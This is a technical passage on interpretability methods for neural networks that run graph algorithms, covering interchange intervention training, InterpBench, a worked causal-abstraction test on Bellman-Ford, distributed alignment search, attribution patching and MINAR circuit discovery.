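$$s_i^{(t+1)} = \text{inc}(x_i) + \text{keep}(x_i)\, s_i^{(t)} + \sum_{j \in N(i)} \text{push}(e_{ji})\, s_{ji}^{(t)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the node's state, $e_{ji}$ is the state of the edge from $j$ to $i$, and $s_{ji}$ is the number on that edge. The functions inc, keep and push return only 0 or 1. A similar rule updates the numbers on edges.

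On the example graph, such rules could lower b's distance from 5 to 3 in two moves. Node a pushes its distance of 2 onto the weight-1 edge to b, so the edge holds 3. The edge then pushes the 3 to b, where it replaces the old 5. The network learns when to add numbers, but the addition itself is built in, so the network can't make every sum 10 per cent too large.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained this network with hints on six tasks from SALSA-CLRS, using graphs of at most 16 nodes. It scored 100 per cent on all six tasks, on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. The table gives the scores on 1,600-node graphs for a Pointer Graph Network, the stronger of their two baselines on this dataset.

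| Task | Baseline, correct nodes (%) | Baseline, entirely correct graphs (%) | Discrete network, both measures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.5 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Depth-first search | 23.1 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Dijkstra | 84.5 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Prim | 66.8 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Maximal independent set | 98.9 | 5.2 | 100 |

The sixth task, eccentricity, has one answer per graph, and the baseline got it right for 83 per cent of graphs. Without the discrete bottleneck, the new network did no better than the baselines on any task.

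This design allows a stronger check than scoring the network on test graphs, since even perfect scores can't prove that it will always be right. A node's next state depends only on its current state and the messages it receives, and the number of possible combinations is finite and does not grow with the graph. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova confirmed by hand that the transitions match the algorithm. They also checked that the smallest-number mark always raises an edge's attention weight, so the network uses numbers to choose between neighbours whose states are equally important. Together these checks guarantee a correct run on a graph of any size.

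The guarantee applies to a particular trained network after someone has checked it. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova can't promise that training will always produce a correct network, although they found it reliable in practice. Training takes less than an hour on one processor. The restrictions limit what the network can express. For example, it can't average over all of a node's neighbours in one step, which ordinary attention does easily.

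Hints were essential to these results. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also trained discrete networks on breadth-first search without hints, varying the size of the training graphs, the number of states, the training length and the schedule for making the states discrete. No network reached a perfect validation score. In the best ones, they found that a network with $k$ states used them to record how many edges separate a node from the source. On the example graph, that would mean one state for s, another for a and b, and a third for c. These states match the layers of the search, but there are too few of them for a graph where some node is more than $k$ edges from the source.

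The textbook-style solution needs only two node states and two edge states. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that a network this small would have to work on graphs of any size if it were perfect on sufficiently varied validation data. When more states were available, the network learned a procedure that resembles breadth-first search only up to a certain distance. This was at least directly visible, because the states are discrete.

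### Training on the interventions themselves

Hints reward a network for storing the right values during ordinary runs. Interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced, rewards it for responding correctly when someone changes those values. The researcher first chooses a causal model $C$ and an alignment map Π that assigns each variable $V$ to some part of the network $N$. An interchange intervention is the kind of swap used in the addition example: the network runs on $x$, but the part assigned to $V$ takes its activity from another input $x'$. The algorithm undergoes the same swap, and its output becomes the target:

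$$\sum_{x,\, x'} \text{Loss}\Big(\text{IntInv}(C, x, x', V),\ \text{IntInv}\big(N, x, x', \Pi(V)\big)\Big)$$

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. On (1, 1), for instance, the sum is 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05.

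The hypothesis is that $h_1$ stands for the first input and $h_2$ for the second. To test it, one can run the network on (0, 1), where $h_2$ is 0.5, and replace $h_1$ with its value on (1, 0), which is 0.45. Under the hypothesis, both stored inputs are now true, so the output should be "true". But the sum is 0.95, which is below the threshold, so the network outputs "false". It normally reaches the threshold only because each hidden value gets a small contribution from the other input.

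Each of the two hidden values has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, giving 32 interventions in total. The network fails on 6 of them, so its interchange-intervention accuracy is 81.25 per cent despite its perfect behaviour. One training update on one of the failures raised the main weights slightly and lowered the threshold, after which all 32 interventions succeeded.

Zero loss over all pairs of inputs guarantees that the causal model is an abstraction of the network under the chosen map, but in practice researchers can test only a sample of pairs. The basic version of the loss also covers only one intermediate variable at a time, so it doesn't directly test what happens when several variables change together.

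Geiger and colleagues compared interchange intervention training with multi-task training in three larger case studies, on images, navigation commands and sentence pairs. In multi-task training, a small model learns to decode each variable from the network's vectors, and the network's own weights change to make this easier. Hints work in much the same way. Interchange intervention training gave better results in all the experiments, including on how well the network matched the causal model. This suggests that hints are a weaker way to fix a network's algorithm, although none of the three tasks involved running a graph algorithm step by step.

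The method never intervenes on the parts of the network that the map leaves out, so those parts can contribute to the computation. Gupta and colleagues set out to close this gap. They illustrate it with a three-node network in which only one node is supposed to take part in computing 3x + 2. The network can be perfectly accurate and pass every intervention on that node while the other two still influence the output.

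Strict interchange intervention training adds a second loss. It replaces the activity of an unassigned component with that component's activity on another input, and penalises the network if the output differs from the correct answer for the original input. This prevents the component from carrying information about the input that affects the output. The component may still contribute a constant, and the restriction covers only inputs like those in training.

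With this method, Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, the causal model is a program compiled by Tracr, and the network has extra attention heads that the program doesn't need. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit from GPT-2 that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. They trained the 16 main networks until each passed every intervention on a validation set, both inside and outside the circuit. Training usually took one to eight hours per network on one graphics card. Without the strict loss, some components outside the intended circuit had large effects on the output.

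The InterpBench networks are more realistic than compiled ones. Their weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network. Gupta and colleagues also removed components that a circuit-discovery method had rejected and measured how accuracy changed. On all 11 randomly chosen tasks, the changes in the InterpBench networks matched those in ordinarily trained networks more closely than the changes in the Tracr networks did.

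The collection can also separate good methods from bad ones. Circuit-discovery methods, such as the one He and colleagues used on their shortest-path network, search for the few components or connections that produce a behaviour. On InterpBench, ACDC clearly beat a version of subnetwork probing that selects whole components (p ≈ 0.0004), whereas an earlier comparison was much less clear. Edge attribution patching, a faster method based on gradients, did poorly in its basic form, but an improved version was a strong competitor to ACDC.

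An InterpBench network scores 100 per cent on interchange interventions because its builders kept training it until it did. Running the same interventions and finding a match therefore confirms that the training worked and the code is correct, but it doesn't show that interchange interventions can identify an unknown algorithm. The network provides a more independent test of other kinds of method. ACDC falls in between. It discards connections if replacing the activity they carry has little effect on the output, which is close to what the strict loss trains for, and this may partly explain its good result.

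The answer key is also coarse. It lists which attention head or MLP computes which variable, but not how the component computes it or how its output vector encodes the result. Two networks with the same key could therefore work differently inside each component. These networks also don't show what ordinary training would produce, because the researchers chose the algorithm and its location in the network in advance.

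### What each kind of network can test

| Approach | What researchers know | Resemblance to ordinary trained networks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The value at every node after each step, up to scale, if the loss is close to its minimum | Low, with very few non-zero weights | Little computation, but a new proof for each algorithm |
| Compilation | The purpose of every weight | Very low | No training, but someone has to write the program in a restricted language |
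| Design | Every change of state, once someone has checked them all | Low, with discrete states and hard attention | Under an hour of training, plus hints and manual checks |
| Strict intervention training | Which component computes which variable, on sampled inputs | Highest of the four | One to eight hours of training per network |

The guarantees get weaker as the networks become more realistic. None of these approaches covers the standard case of a message-passing network trained on Bellman-Ford's hints. InterpBench consists of transformers that run short programs on sequences. The discrete networks find shortest paths with Dijkstra's algorithm. The candidates for Bellman-Ford are the compiled graph networks and the sparse network from the proof.

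The sparse network makes a good first test because the right alignment map and many wrong ones are known. A method should accept b's scaled distance as the variable and reject, for example, the weight of a single edge. The test is easy because each node's vector has only one non-zero entry. A researcher could make it harder by multiplying every node's vector by a fixed invertible matrix after the first layer and undoing this at the start of the second. This would spread the distance over all the entries, as it may be in an ordinary network, without changing the algorithm.

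## Running an interchange-intervention test on Bellman-Ford

The sparse network from the shortest-path proof has a known procedure, so it is a good place to try the test that an abstraction claim has to pass. An experimenter replaces one internal value with the value it had on another graph, lets the network finish, and checks whether its output matches Bellman-Ford's after the same replacement. The test requires a causal model of the algorithm, a proposal for where the network stores each variable, and the algorithm's answer for every replacement.

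### The definitions

Geiger and colleagues give the formal definitions in *Causal Abstraction*. In a causal model where no variable depends on itself through a chain of mechanisms, the inputs determine all the other values. An intervention replaces the mechanisms of some variables with constants.

Let $D_v^{(t)}$ be the distance at node $v$ after step $t$ of Bellman-Ford. The edge weights and starting distances are the inputs, and the mechanism for every later distance is the algorithm's usual update. In a two-step run on the example graph, the four distances after step 1 are intermediate variables and the four distances after step 2 are the outputs.

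An alignment map has two parts. The first, Π, assigns a separate group of neurons $\Pi_X$ to each variable $X$ of the algorithm and puts the remaining neurons in a leftover group. The second is a function $\pi_X$ for each variable, which translates that group's activity into a value of $X$. Suppose the network's first layer stores half of each node's distance as a single number, which is one of the scales the theorem allows. Then Π assigns the number at node a to $D_a^{(1)}$, and $\pi(h) = 2h$.

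Applying these functions to all the groups translates a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. Call this translation τ. The map also translates an intervention $i$ on the network into an intervention $\omega(i)$ on the algorithm. Setting the number at node a to 3.0, for example, translates into setting $D_a^{(1)}$ to 6. The algorithm $A$ is an exact abstraction of the network $N$ under the map if

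$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(N_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a translation. Here $N_i$ is the network after the intervention, and Solve gives the values of all its variables.

An interchange intervention takes the new value from another run. Let $\text{IntInv}(M, x, x', X)$ be the output of a model $M$ on the base input $x$ when $X$ has the value it would have on the source input $x'$. (A source input is unrelated to the source node s.) For a set $P$ of input pairs, the interchange-intervention accuracy of a variable $X$ is

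$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(x,\,x') \in P} \mathbb{1}\Big[\text{IntInv}(N, x, x', \Pi_X) = \text{IntInv}(A, x, x', X)\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If the source input is always the same as the base input, each swap puts back the value that was already there, and the score is ordinary accuracy.

Trained networks rarely satisfy the exact definition, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction. The researcher chooses a measure of similarity between the two models' states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the mean. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the special case where the measure is agreement on the output and the statistic is the mean. For distances, average error is often more useful than exact agreement, because a trained network will almost never output exactly 5 when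 Bellman-Ford does.

A perfect score on one variable does not establish exact abstraction, which also covers changes to several variables at once. If node a takes a distance of 6 from one graph and node b a distance of 1 from another, Bellman-Ford continues from (0, 6, 1, ∞) and gives (0, 2, 1, 4) after step 2. A network could handle each change separately and still fail on the combination. In a task Geiger and colleagues describe, with four inputs that each take one of three values, there are 6,561 possible swaps of a single variable and 531,441 of two variables from different sources. Edge weights can be any non-negative number, so an experimenter can test only a sample of the possible swaps for Bellman-Ford.

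The definition allows one network to have several correct abstractions, because a map may merge values that are distinct in the network. If π maps every finite distance to 1 and infinity to 0, the distances in a Bellman-Ford network behave exactly like the bits of breadth-first search, even under intervention. An abstraction claim must therefore include the map, since the finite-distance trick fails the test for breadth-first search when the map matches those bits to the reachability marks, but passes when it matches them to the distances.

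### A two-step test on the example graph

The base input is the example graph. After its first layer, the half-distance network stores 0 at s, 1.0 at a and 2.5 at b. Node c holds a large number that represents infinity, which is 50 if unreached nodes start at 100. The second layer adds half of each edge weight, takes the minimum and doubles it, which gives (0, 2, 3, 8).

The source input uses the same graph, except that the edge s–a has weight 6 instead of 2. Node a therefore has a distance of 6 after step 1, and the network stores 3.0 there. The experimenter copies this 3.0 into node a in the base run and leaves everything else unchanged, including the base graph's edge weights.

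Bellman-Ford makes a definite prediction for this swap. It continues from distances of 0, 6, 5 and ∞:

- Node a returns to 2, because s still offers it a route of length 2.
- Node b stays at 5, because the route through a would now have length 6 + 1 = 7.
- Node c gets min(6 + 7, 5 + 3) = 8, as before.

The predicted output is therefore (0, 2, 5, 8). The half-distance network produces the same output. At node b, for instance, it computes 2 × min(2.5, 0 + 2.5, 3.0 + 0.5) = 5.

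When edge s–a has weight 1 in the source graph, the activation at a becomes 0.5. Node a keeps its distance of 1, b gets 1 + 1 = 2, and c gets 8 through either neighbour, so the prediction is (0, 1, 2, 8). The network can keep the distance of 1 at node a because the design in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* gives every node an edge of weight 0 to itself.

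| Weight of s–a in the source graph | Activation copied into a | Predicted output (s, a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | (0, 1, 2, 8) |
| 2 (same as base) | 1.0 | (0, 2, 3, 8) |
| 3 | 1.5 | (0, 2, 4, 8) |
| 4 | 2.0 | (0, 2, 5, 8) |
| 6 | 3.0 | (0, 2, 5, 8) |

A network that ignores this state would output (0, 2, 3, 8) in every row. If the network uses the state as Bellman-Ford does, the output at b follows min(5, 2h + 1), where $h$ is the copied activation. This output rises linearly until $h$ reaches 2.0 and then stays flat, because the direct route from s is then shorter. Outputs at a and c have similar bends at 1.0 and 0.5. Checking for these bends is more informative than counting matches, since a network that merely passed a's number on to b would produce a line without a bend.

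The number for a distance of 6 comes from the network itself, so the experimenter does not need to know how the network encodes distances. Someone inserting a chosen number would need to know that this network stores half the distance.

However, the experimenter can insert only values that some source graph produces. The distance at s is 0 on every graph, and c is always unreached after step 1 because it has no edge to s. As a result, only two of the four intermediate variables can take a new value.

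This swap also can't distinguish a's distance from the weight of the edge s–a, because the two are equal after one step. Swapping at node b after step 2 of a three-step run can separate distance from edge weight. In a source graph where s–a has weight 1 and a–b has weight 2, b's distance after step 2 is 1 + 2 = 3, as in the base graph, but the last edge on the route has weight 2 instead of 1. If the map picks out b's distance, the swap should change nothing, and c should still finish at 6. If it picks out the weight of the last edge and the network uses that weight, the output may change.

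### Choosing the node and the source graph

Unlike a feedforward network, a graph network applies the same weights at every node. He and colleagues point out that each neuron therefore has several activations on a single graph, one for each node. They look for one circuit that all graphs share, so they keep a single copy of each neuron and average its scores over the nodes. An interchange test has to keep the copies separate, because the distances at a and b are different variables. He and colleagues' shortest-path network passes eight numbers per node from the first layer to the second, or 32 on the example graph. Only the eight at node a are candidates for representing a's distance.

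The shared weights also make the claim stricter. If the network computes distances with the same functions everywhere, the same translation π should work at every node. If it also applies the same processor at every step, π should work after every step too. An experimenter can therefore fit π at some nodes and test it at others.

It should even be possible to copy a value between nodes. Copying b's 2.5 into node a sets a's distance to 5, for which Bellman-Ford predicts (0, 2, 5, 8). This goes beyond the formal definition, in which the new value comes from the same variable on another input. It's also riskier in networks trained on the CLRS benchmark, which gives every node a position number, because copying a whole vector may copy the position number too.

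The source graph should normally have the same nodes and edges as the base graph. The edges determine which distances each mechanism reads, so two runs with different edges would belong to different causal models. He et al. follow the same rule when they create corrupted inputs for circuit discovery, so that the two runs' activations correspond one to one. The standard CLRS data consists of separately generated graphs, so an experimenter would have to create the pairs by giving each graph new weights.

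The corrupted graphs of He and colleagues could serve as source graphs, but not very good ones. Their edge weights are all zero and their starting values are reversed, so the source node starts at 1,000 and all other nodes at 0. If the example graph is corrupted this way, Bellman-Ford gives every node a distance of 0 after one step. Copying this 0 into node a should produce (0, 0, 1, 7), which a network that ignores the state would get wrong. But every corrupted version of the example graph supplies the same 0, so the test could not show whether the network distinguishes a distance of 3 from a distance of 4.

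### How later steps can hide the variable

If we read the output only at the end of a long run, a real intermediate variable can look irrelevant. The table shows both swaps continued for two more steps, as happens when the two-layer network runs twice in a row.

| After step | Ordinary run | a raised to 6 | a lowered to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2, 5, ∞) | (0, 6, 5, ∞) | (0, 1, 5, ∞) |
| 2 | (0, 2, 3, 8) | (0, 2, 5, 8) | (0, 1, 2, 8) |
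| 3 | (0, 2, 3, 6) | (0, 2, 3, 8) | (0, 1, 2, 5) |
| 4 | (0, 2, 3, 6) | (0, 2, 3, 6) | (0, 1, 2, 5) |

Bellman-Ford has fully corrected the raised value by step 4. The true shortest route is still in the graph, so a receives the correct distance from s at the next step (step 2). The correction then moves along the route one edge per step, reaching b at step 3 and c at step 4. The lowered value is never corrected, like any underestimate in Bellman-Ford.

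An experimenter who compared only the final outputs would see no effect from the raised value and might conclude that the network doesn't use a's distance. The experimenter could also make the opposite mistake, because a network that ignores the state can still score well. Suppose there are ten source graphs, with weights from 1 to 10 on the edge s–a. After two steps, nine of the ten swaps should change the output, so a network that ignores the state scores 10 per cent. After four steps, only the swap with weight 1 should change it, so the same network scores 90 per cent.

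Scoring nodes separately inflates the result as well. Even in the two-step test, most of these swaps change only the distance at b, so the network that ignores the state would get 75 per cent of the individual distances right.

The problem is worse on the CLRS benchmark, which scores predecessors rather than distances. After four steps, all three runs in the table have the same predecessors: s for a, a for b, and b for c. Neither swap would affect the benchmark score, although the lowered value changes three of the four distances.

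One simple remedy is to decode the hints as soon as the swap can have affected them. At step 2, for example, raising a's distance changes b's distance and switches its predecessor from a to s. Another is to report separately the swaps that should change the algorithm's output. In their 2021 experiments on language, Geiger and colleagues calculated success rates only from interventions that changed the output label. The remaining swaps are still worth reporting, because a network also departs from the algorithm if its output changes when the algorithm's doesn't.

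Using only lowered values would avoid the correction, but a network that learned from correct hints has not been trained on underestimates. During an ordinary run of Bellman-Ford, distances are often too high but never too low. The network might therefore respond arbitrarily to the inserted 1 even if it handles every ordinary state correctly. Raised values are closer to the training data, so a careful test would use both and measure their effects after a single step.

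### Searching for the variable with a learned rotation

In the half-distance network, one number per node holds the distance. Trained networks can spread a variable over several neurons, and He and colleagues found a simple case of this. In an earlier version of their experiment, the graphs lacked the extra edge from each node to itself, so the minimum over neighbours left out the node's own distance. The trained network made up for this with two neurons. One held the shortest distance that any neighbour offered, and the other held the amount by which this offer exceeded the node's own distance, or zero if it didn't. Subtracting the second from the first gives the minimum:

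$$\min(\text{offer},\ \text{own}) = \text{offer} - \max(0,\ \text{offer} - \text{own})$$

The actual weights match this formula closely but not exactly. The second neuron becomes active only when the offer is about 3 per cent larger than the node's own distance.

Suppose a network followed the formula exactly and its next layer used only the difference between the two neurons. At the source node s in the base graph, with 1,000 in place of infinity, the offer (through a) and the excess are both 1,002, so the difference is the correct distance of 0. In the graph where s–a has weight 6, both are 1,005 (through b). Copying only the first neuron's value from that graph into the base run changes the difference to 1,005 − 1,002 = 3. The distance at s is 0 in both graphs, so Bellman-Ford predicts no change, and the test would wrongly count against the network.

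Rotating the coordinates solves this problem. If $p$ is the offer and $q$ the excess, a 45-degree rotation gives

$$z_1 = \frac{p - q}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{p + q}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The distance now lies entirely in $z_1$, which is 0 in both graphs, so swapping $z_1$ leaves node s unchanged. The experimenter can read the right rotation from the weights here, but has to search for it in a network with hundreds of dimensions.

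Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search for this purpose. The network's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only a rotation matrix $R$. Each training example works as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the vector at the chosen place in each run.
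2. Rotate both vectors with $R$.
3. Replace the first $k$ entries of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back and let the base run continue from it.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap, and adjust $R$ to reduce the difference.

With $h$ for the base vector and $h'$ for the source vector, the vector that enters the base run is

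$$R^{-1}\big(S\,R\,h' + (I - S)\,R\,h\big)$$

where $S$ keeps the first $k$ entries and sets the rest to zero. For Bellman-Ford, a training example would consist of a graph, a copy with new weights, a node, a step, and the distances that the algorithm computes after the swap. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same format of a base input, a counterfactual input and a label from the algorithm. Interchange intervention training has a very similar loss, but it changes the network to fit a fixed map, while distributed alignment search changes the map to fit a fixed network.

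*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network. The search can locate the proposed variables, but it can't identify a better algorithm if the score is low.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a small feedforward network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs are equal or both unequal. The natural algorithm checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. For the variables holding those two results, the best learned rotation of the first hidden layer reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, while the best map that assigned whole neurons to variables reached 73 per cent. Learned rotations scored between 51 and 67 per cent in the second layer and about 50 per cent, which is chance, in the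 third. Searching only the second or third layer would therefore have missed variables that the network computes. These scores come from the examples used to train the rotation, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than scores on new examples.

Their second experiment exposed a subtler problem. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, and found a part of its vector that seemed to store whether the first word entails the second. Swapping this part gave 100 per cent accuracy. But a second rotation could split it into the identities of the two words with 97 to 98 per cent accuracy, so the model had stored those identities at that point rather than the relation between the words.

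A network for shortest paths could similarly store b's distance of 3 as two separate numbers, a's distance of 2 and the edge weight of 1, and add them later. Swapping both numbers together would have the same effect as swapping the sum. A graph network that takes the minimum of each entry separately can't easily work this way. b's candidates would be (0, 5) through s and (2, 1) through a, and the minimum of each entry would give (0, 1), which adds up to 1 instead of 3. A transformer has no such minimum, so the experimenter should look for such a split before concluding that the network has already done the addition.

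The experimenter also has to choose $k$, the number of dimensions to swap. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), which looks for number variables at individual time steps, repeats the search with different sizes, keeps the best result and evaluates it on held-out interventions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) makes the size part of the training by giving each rotated entry a mask value between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the entry comes from the source run. For distances in a step-trained network, $k = 1$ is a sensible start, because the hint decoder is usually linear and already reads the distance along one direction. If the search finds a different direction, that would suggest that the network's next step doesn't use the number that the decoder reads.

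*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general version, in which any learnable, invertible function can replace the rotation. The transformed vector has one part for each variable and another for activity irrelevant to the behaviour. More general functions can find variables that a rotation misses, but a flexible enough function may match the algorithm to networks that don't run it.

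A failed swap doesn't prove that the variable is absent, because even the correct rotation can create states that no ordinary input produces. In the two-neuron example, node a normally has an offer of 2 and an excess of 0. Swapping in $z_1$ from the graph where s–a has weight 1 gives an offer of 1.5 and an excess of 0.5. The difference is 1, as it should be, but node a never has this combination after the network's first step, because the offer from s is always smaller than a's starting value of 1,000 and leaves no excess. A later layer that used the two neurons in any way other than taking their difference could produce unpredictable outputs. Geiger and colleagues noticed the same effect in their 2022 example with two true-or-false inputs, where one intervention produced a hidden state that no input could.

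### The missing test on step-trained networks

No published study seems to have run an interchange test on a network trained with Bellman-Ford's hints, or on any other network trained on the CLRS tasks, although one may exist under another name. The closest published work, by He and colleagues, studied a shortest-path network and another network trained on seven CLRS tasks. They scored connections by their estimated effect on the output and then removed them. This can show that a connection matters, but not that the rest of the network uses the value it carries as a distance of 6. Their shortest-path network also learned from the result of two steps, without hints.

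Mirjanić and colleagues intervened on the vectors of a Bellman-Ford network by removing directions or adding noise, but Bellman-Ford doesn't specify what the output should be after such changes. *Introducing Expertise Logic into Graph Representation Learning from A Causal Perspective* (2023) uses interchange interventions on a graph network as a training objective to teach it expert knowledge, not to test whether it executes an algorithm.

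The experiment needs only a trained message-passing network, reweighted copies of its test graphs, and an ordinary implementation of Bellman-Ford that accepts a changed distance in the middle of a run. The most useful result would be the interchange-intervention accuracy for each step, measured on new graphs one step after the swap, with raised and lowered values reported separately. It should be reported alongside the score of a network that ignores every swap, because that score can be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent on the example graph alone. The swaps should also be large compared with the network's usual error. If its distances are typically off by 0.2, a predicted change from 3 to 5 is easy to detect, but a change from 3 to 3.1 isn't.

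Step-trained networks need one more measurement, because most of them pass a distance to the next step through both the node's vector and the fed-back hint. Suppose an experimenter replaces a's vector with the one from the graph where s–a has weight 6 but keeps the fed-back distance at 2. The network relies on the vector if b is 5 and on the hint if b is 3. Any other value would suggest that it mixes the two. Replacing only the hint gives the reverse test, and replacing both should give the full effect of the swap. Without these separate tests, a low score for the vector could just mean that the network gets the distance from the hint.

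The map should also work on larger graphs. Because the weights are the same at every node, an experimenter can learn the rotation on graphs of 16 nodes and apply it unchanged to graphs of 64. If ordinary accuracy drops on the larger graphs while the swaps still have the predicted effects after each step, the errors probably come from small inaccuracies that build up over the run. If the swaps also stop working, the network may be using a different procedure on the larger graphs or storing distances differently. Fitting a new rotation on those graphs would help distinguish these two explanations.

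A message-passing network whose messages include the edge weights gives the hypothesis a fairer test than the standard attention network of *Mind The Gap*, whose messages leave them out. A low score on the attention network might mean only that its processor never adds up a distance.

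## Recovering circuits and rules from a trained network

Unlike an interchange test, circuit discovery does not need a proposed algorithm. Researchers first isolate the connections that produce a behaviour, then work out what those connections compute. He et al. adapted this approach to graph networks in a toolbox called MINAR and, as far as they know, were the first to do so.

### Estimating the effect of every connection

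Activation patching directly tests whether a connection matters by changing the signal it carries and rerunning the rest of the network. Each connection needs a separate run, so testing all 18,240 connections in the shortest-path network that He and colleagues studied would take 18,240 runs per graph.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to the connections between parts of language models. The network runs once on an ordinary input and once on a corrupted version of it, which gives each connection an ordinary signal $e$ and a corrupted signal $e'$. A backward pass, the same computation that supplies gradients during training, then gives the slope of some output measure $L$ with respect to every signal. The estimated effect of corrupting one connection is

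$$\Delta_e L = (e' - e)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}$$

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, so it is exact only where $L$ changes linearly with the signal. Computing it for the whole network takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

Attribution patching uses the output's slope to estimate the effect of changing an activation, but Bellman-Ford takes minimums, whose slope changes when a different route becomes the shortest. In the half-distance network from the interchange test, node a stores an activation $h$ of 1.0 after the first layer, and the output at b is min(5, 2h + 1). The slope at that point is 2, so if $h$ rises to 3, attribution patching predicts that b's distance rises by 4. The true rise is 2, because b switches to its direct route of length 5. The estimate can also miss an effect entirely. The output at c is min(8, 2h + 7), and at $h = 1$ the route through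 a is not the shortest, so the slope is 0 and attribution patching predicts no change. Lowering $h$ to 0 reduces c's distance from 8 to 7.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reduces such errors by averaging the slope over several points between the two signals. At b, the slope is 2 as $h$ rises from 1 to 2, and 0 as it rises from 2 to 3. The average slope is 1 and $h$ changes by 2, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2, which is correct. He and colleagues used a version with 20 points, interpolating node features and edge weights between the two input graphs.

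Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate with a second derivative instead. They trace most of the error in language models to nonlinearities downstream of the patched component, and they use the ratio of the correction to the estimate as a warning sign. This would not help with a minimum, because the second derivative of min(5, 2h + 1) is zero everywhere except at the bend. The ratio would stay at zero even though the estimate for b is twice the true effect. Their analysis assumes smooth functions, so they don't claim that it covers this case.

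The estimates can be rough even in language models. In a small model that completes documentation for Python functions, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27). Averaged over three tasks, though, ranking connections by the estimates recovered human-identified circuits better than ACDC, which measures true effects. They suggest using the estimates to discard most connections and ACDC to sort through the rest.

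### From scores to a circuit

He and colleagues average each connection's scores over the nodes and then over the graphs, and take the absolute value at the end:

$$\text{score} = \Bigg|\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}}\ \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} (e'_v - e_v)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_v}\ \Bigg|$$

Here $e_v$ is the connection's signal at node $v$, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of test graphs. Because the absolute value is taken last, positive and negative effects can cancel. For example, a connection with an estimated effect of +0.6 at b and −0.6 at c would look unimportant on those two nodes.

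For shortest paths, the corrupted inputs are the same graphs with zero edge weights and reversed starting values.

Simply keeping the highest-scoring connections can produce fragments that never reach the output. MINAR therefore builds the circuit from complete paths:

1. Rank all connections by score.
2. Take the highest-ranked connection that is not yet in the circuit.
3. Among all paths from an input to an output through this connection, find the one with the highest total score, and add the whole path.
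4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit has received $K$ additions.

The result is always connected and can run as a network on its own. For comparison, He and colleagues also ranked connections by two simpler scores, the weight and the gradient of the loss with respect to it.

### The ten connections of Bellman-Ford

The first test of MINAR used a two-layer network trained with the graphs and the sparsity penalty from *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*. A theorem in that paper predicts a circuit of exactly ten parameters. The training graphs had at most six nodes, and the 300 test graphs had up to 200 nodes.

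| Network | Connections | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 18,240 | 0.0578 |
| Circuit alone | 10 | 0.0545 |
| Full network without the circuit | 18,230 | about 21,871 |

The circuit does slightly better than the full network, so the other connections add nothing useful. The error is based on $|1 - y/\hat{y}|$, where $y$ is the correct distance and $\hat{y}$ is the network's output. The last value is so large because this formula divides by the output, which is probably close to zero once the circuit is removed. For example, if the correct distance is 5 and the output is 0.001, the error is 4,999.

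Every scoring method found these ten connections except the weight gradient, which needed twelve. In four more runs from different starting weights, the circuits used other neurons but computed the same function. This is good evidence that MINAR can find a known circuit, but weak evidence for attribution patching in particular, because ranking connections by their weights worked just as well. The penalty had pushed almost all other weights towards zero, which made the circuit easy to find.

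### Why the final circuit works only from epoch 3,000

The full network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The ten connections that ended up as its circuit did not work by themselves until about epoch 3,000.

Earlier in training, MINAR found larger circuits that were about as accurate as the full network, one with 73 connections at epoch 1,000 and one with 31 at epoch 2,000. The computation was still spread over many connections at that stage, so the ten in the final circuit performed only part of it.

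The penalty would gradually concentrate the computation on fewer routes because it penalizes the absolute size of every weight. Suppose a distance has to pass through two successive weights whose product is 1. A single route can do this with two weights of 1, whose absolute values sum to 2. Splitting the distance equally between two parallel routes takes four weights of about 0.71, which sum to 2.83. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving everything onto one route, without changing any output. Until that move is complete, the route that will remain gives distances that are too small on its own, even though the full network is accurate.

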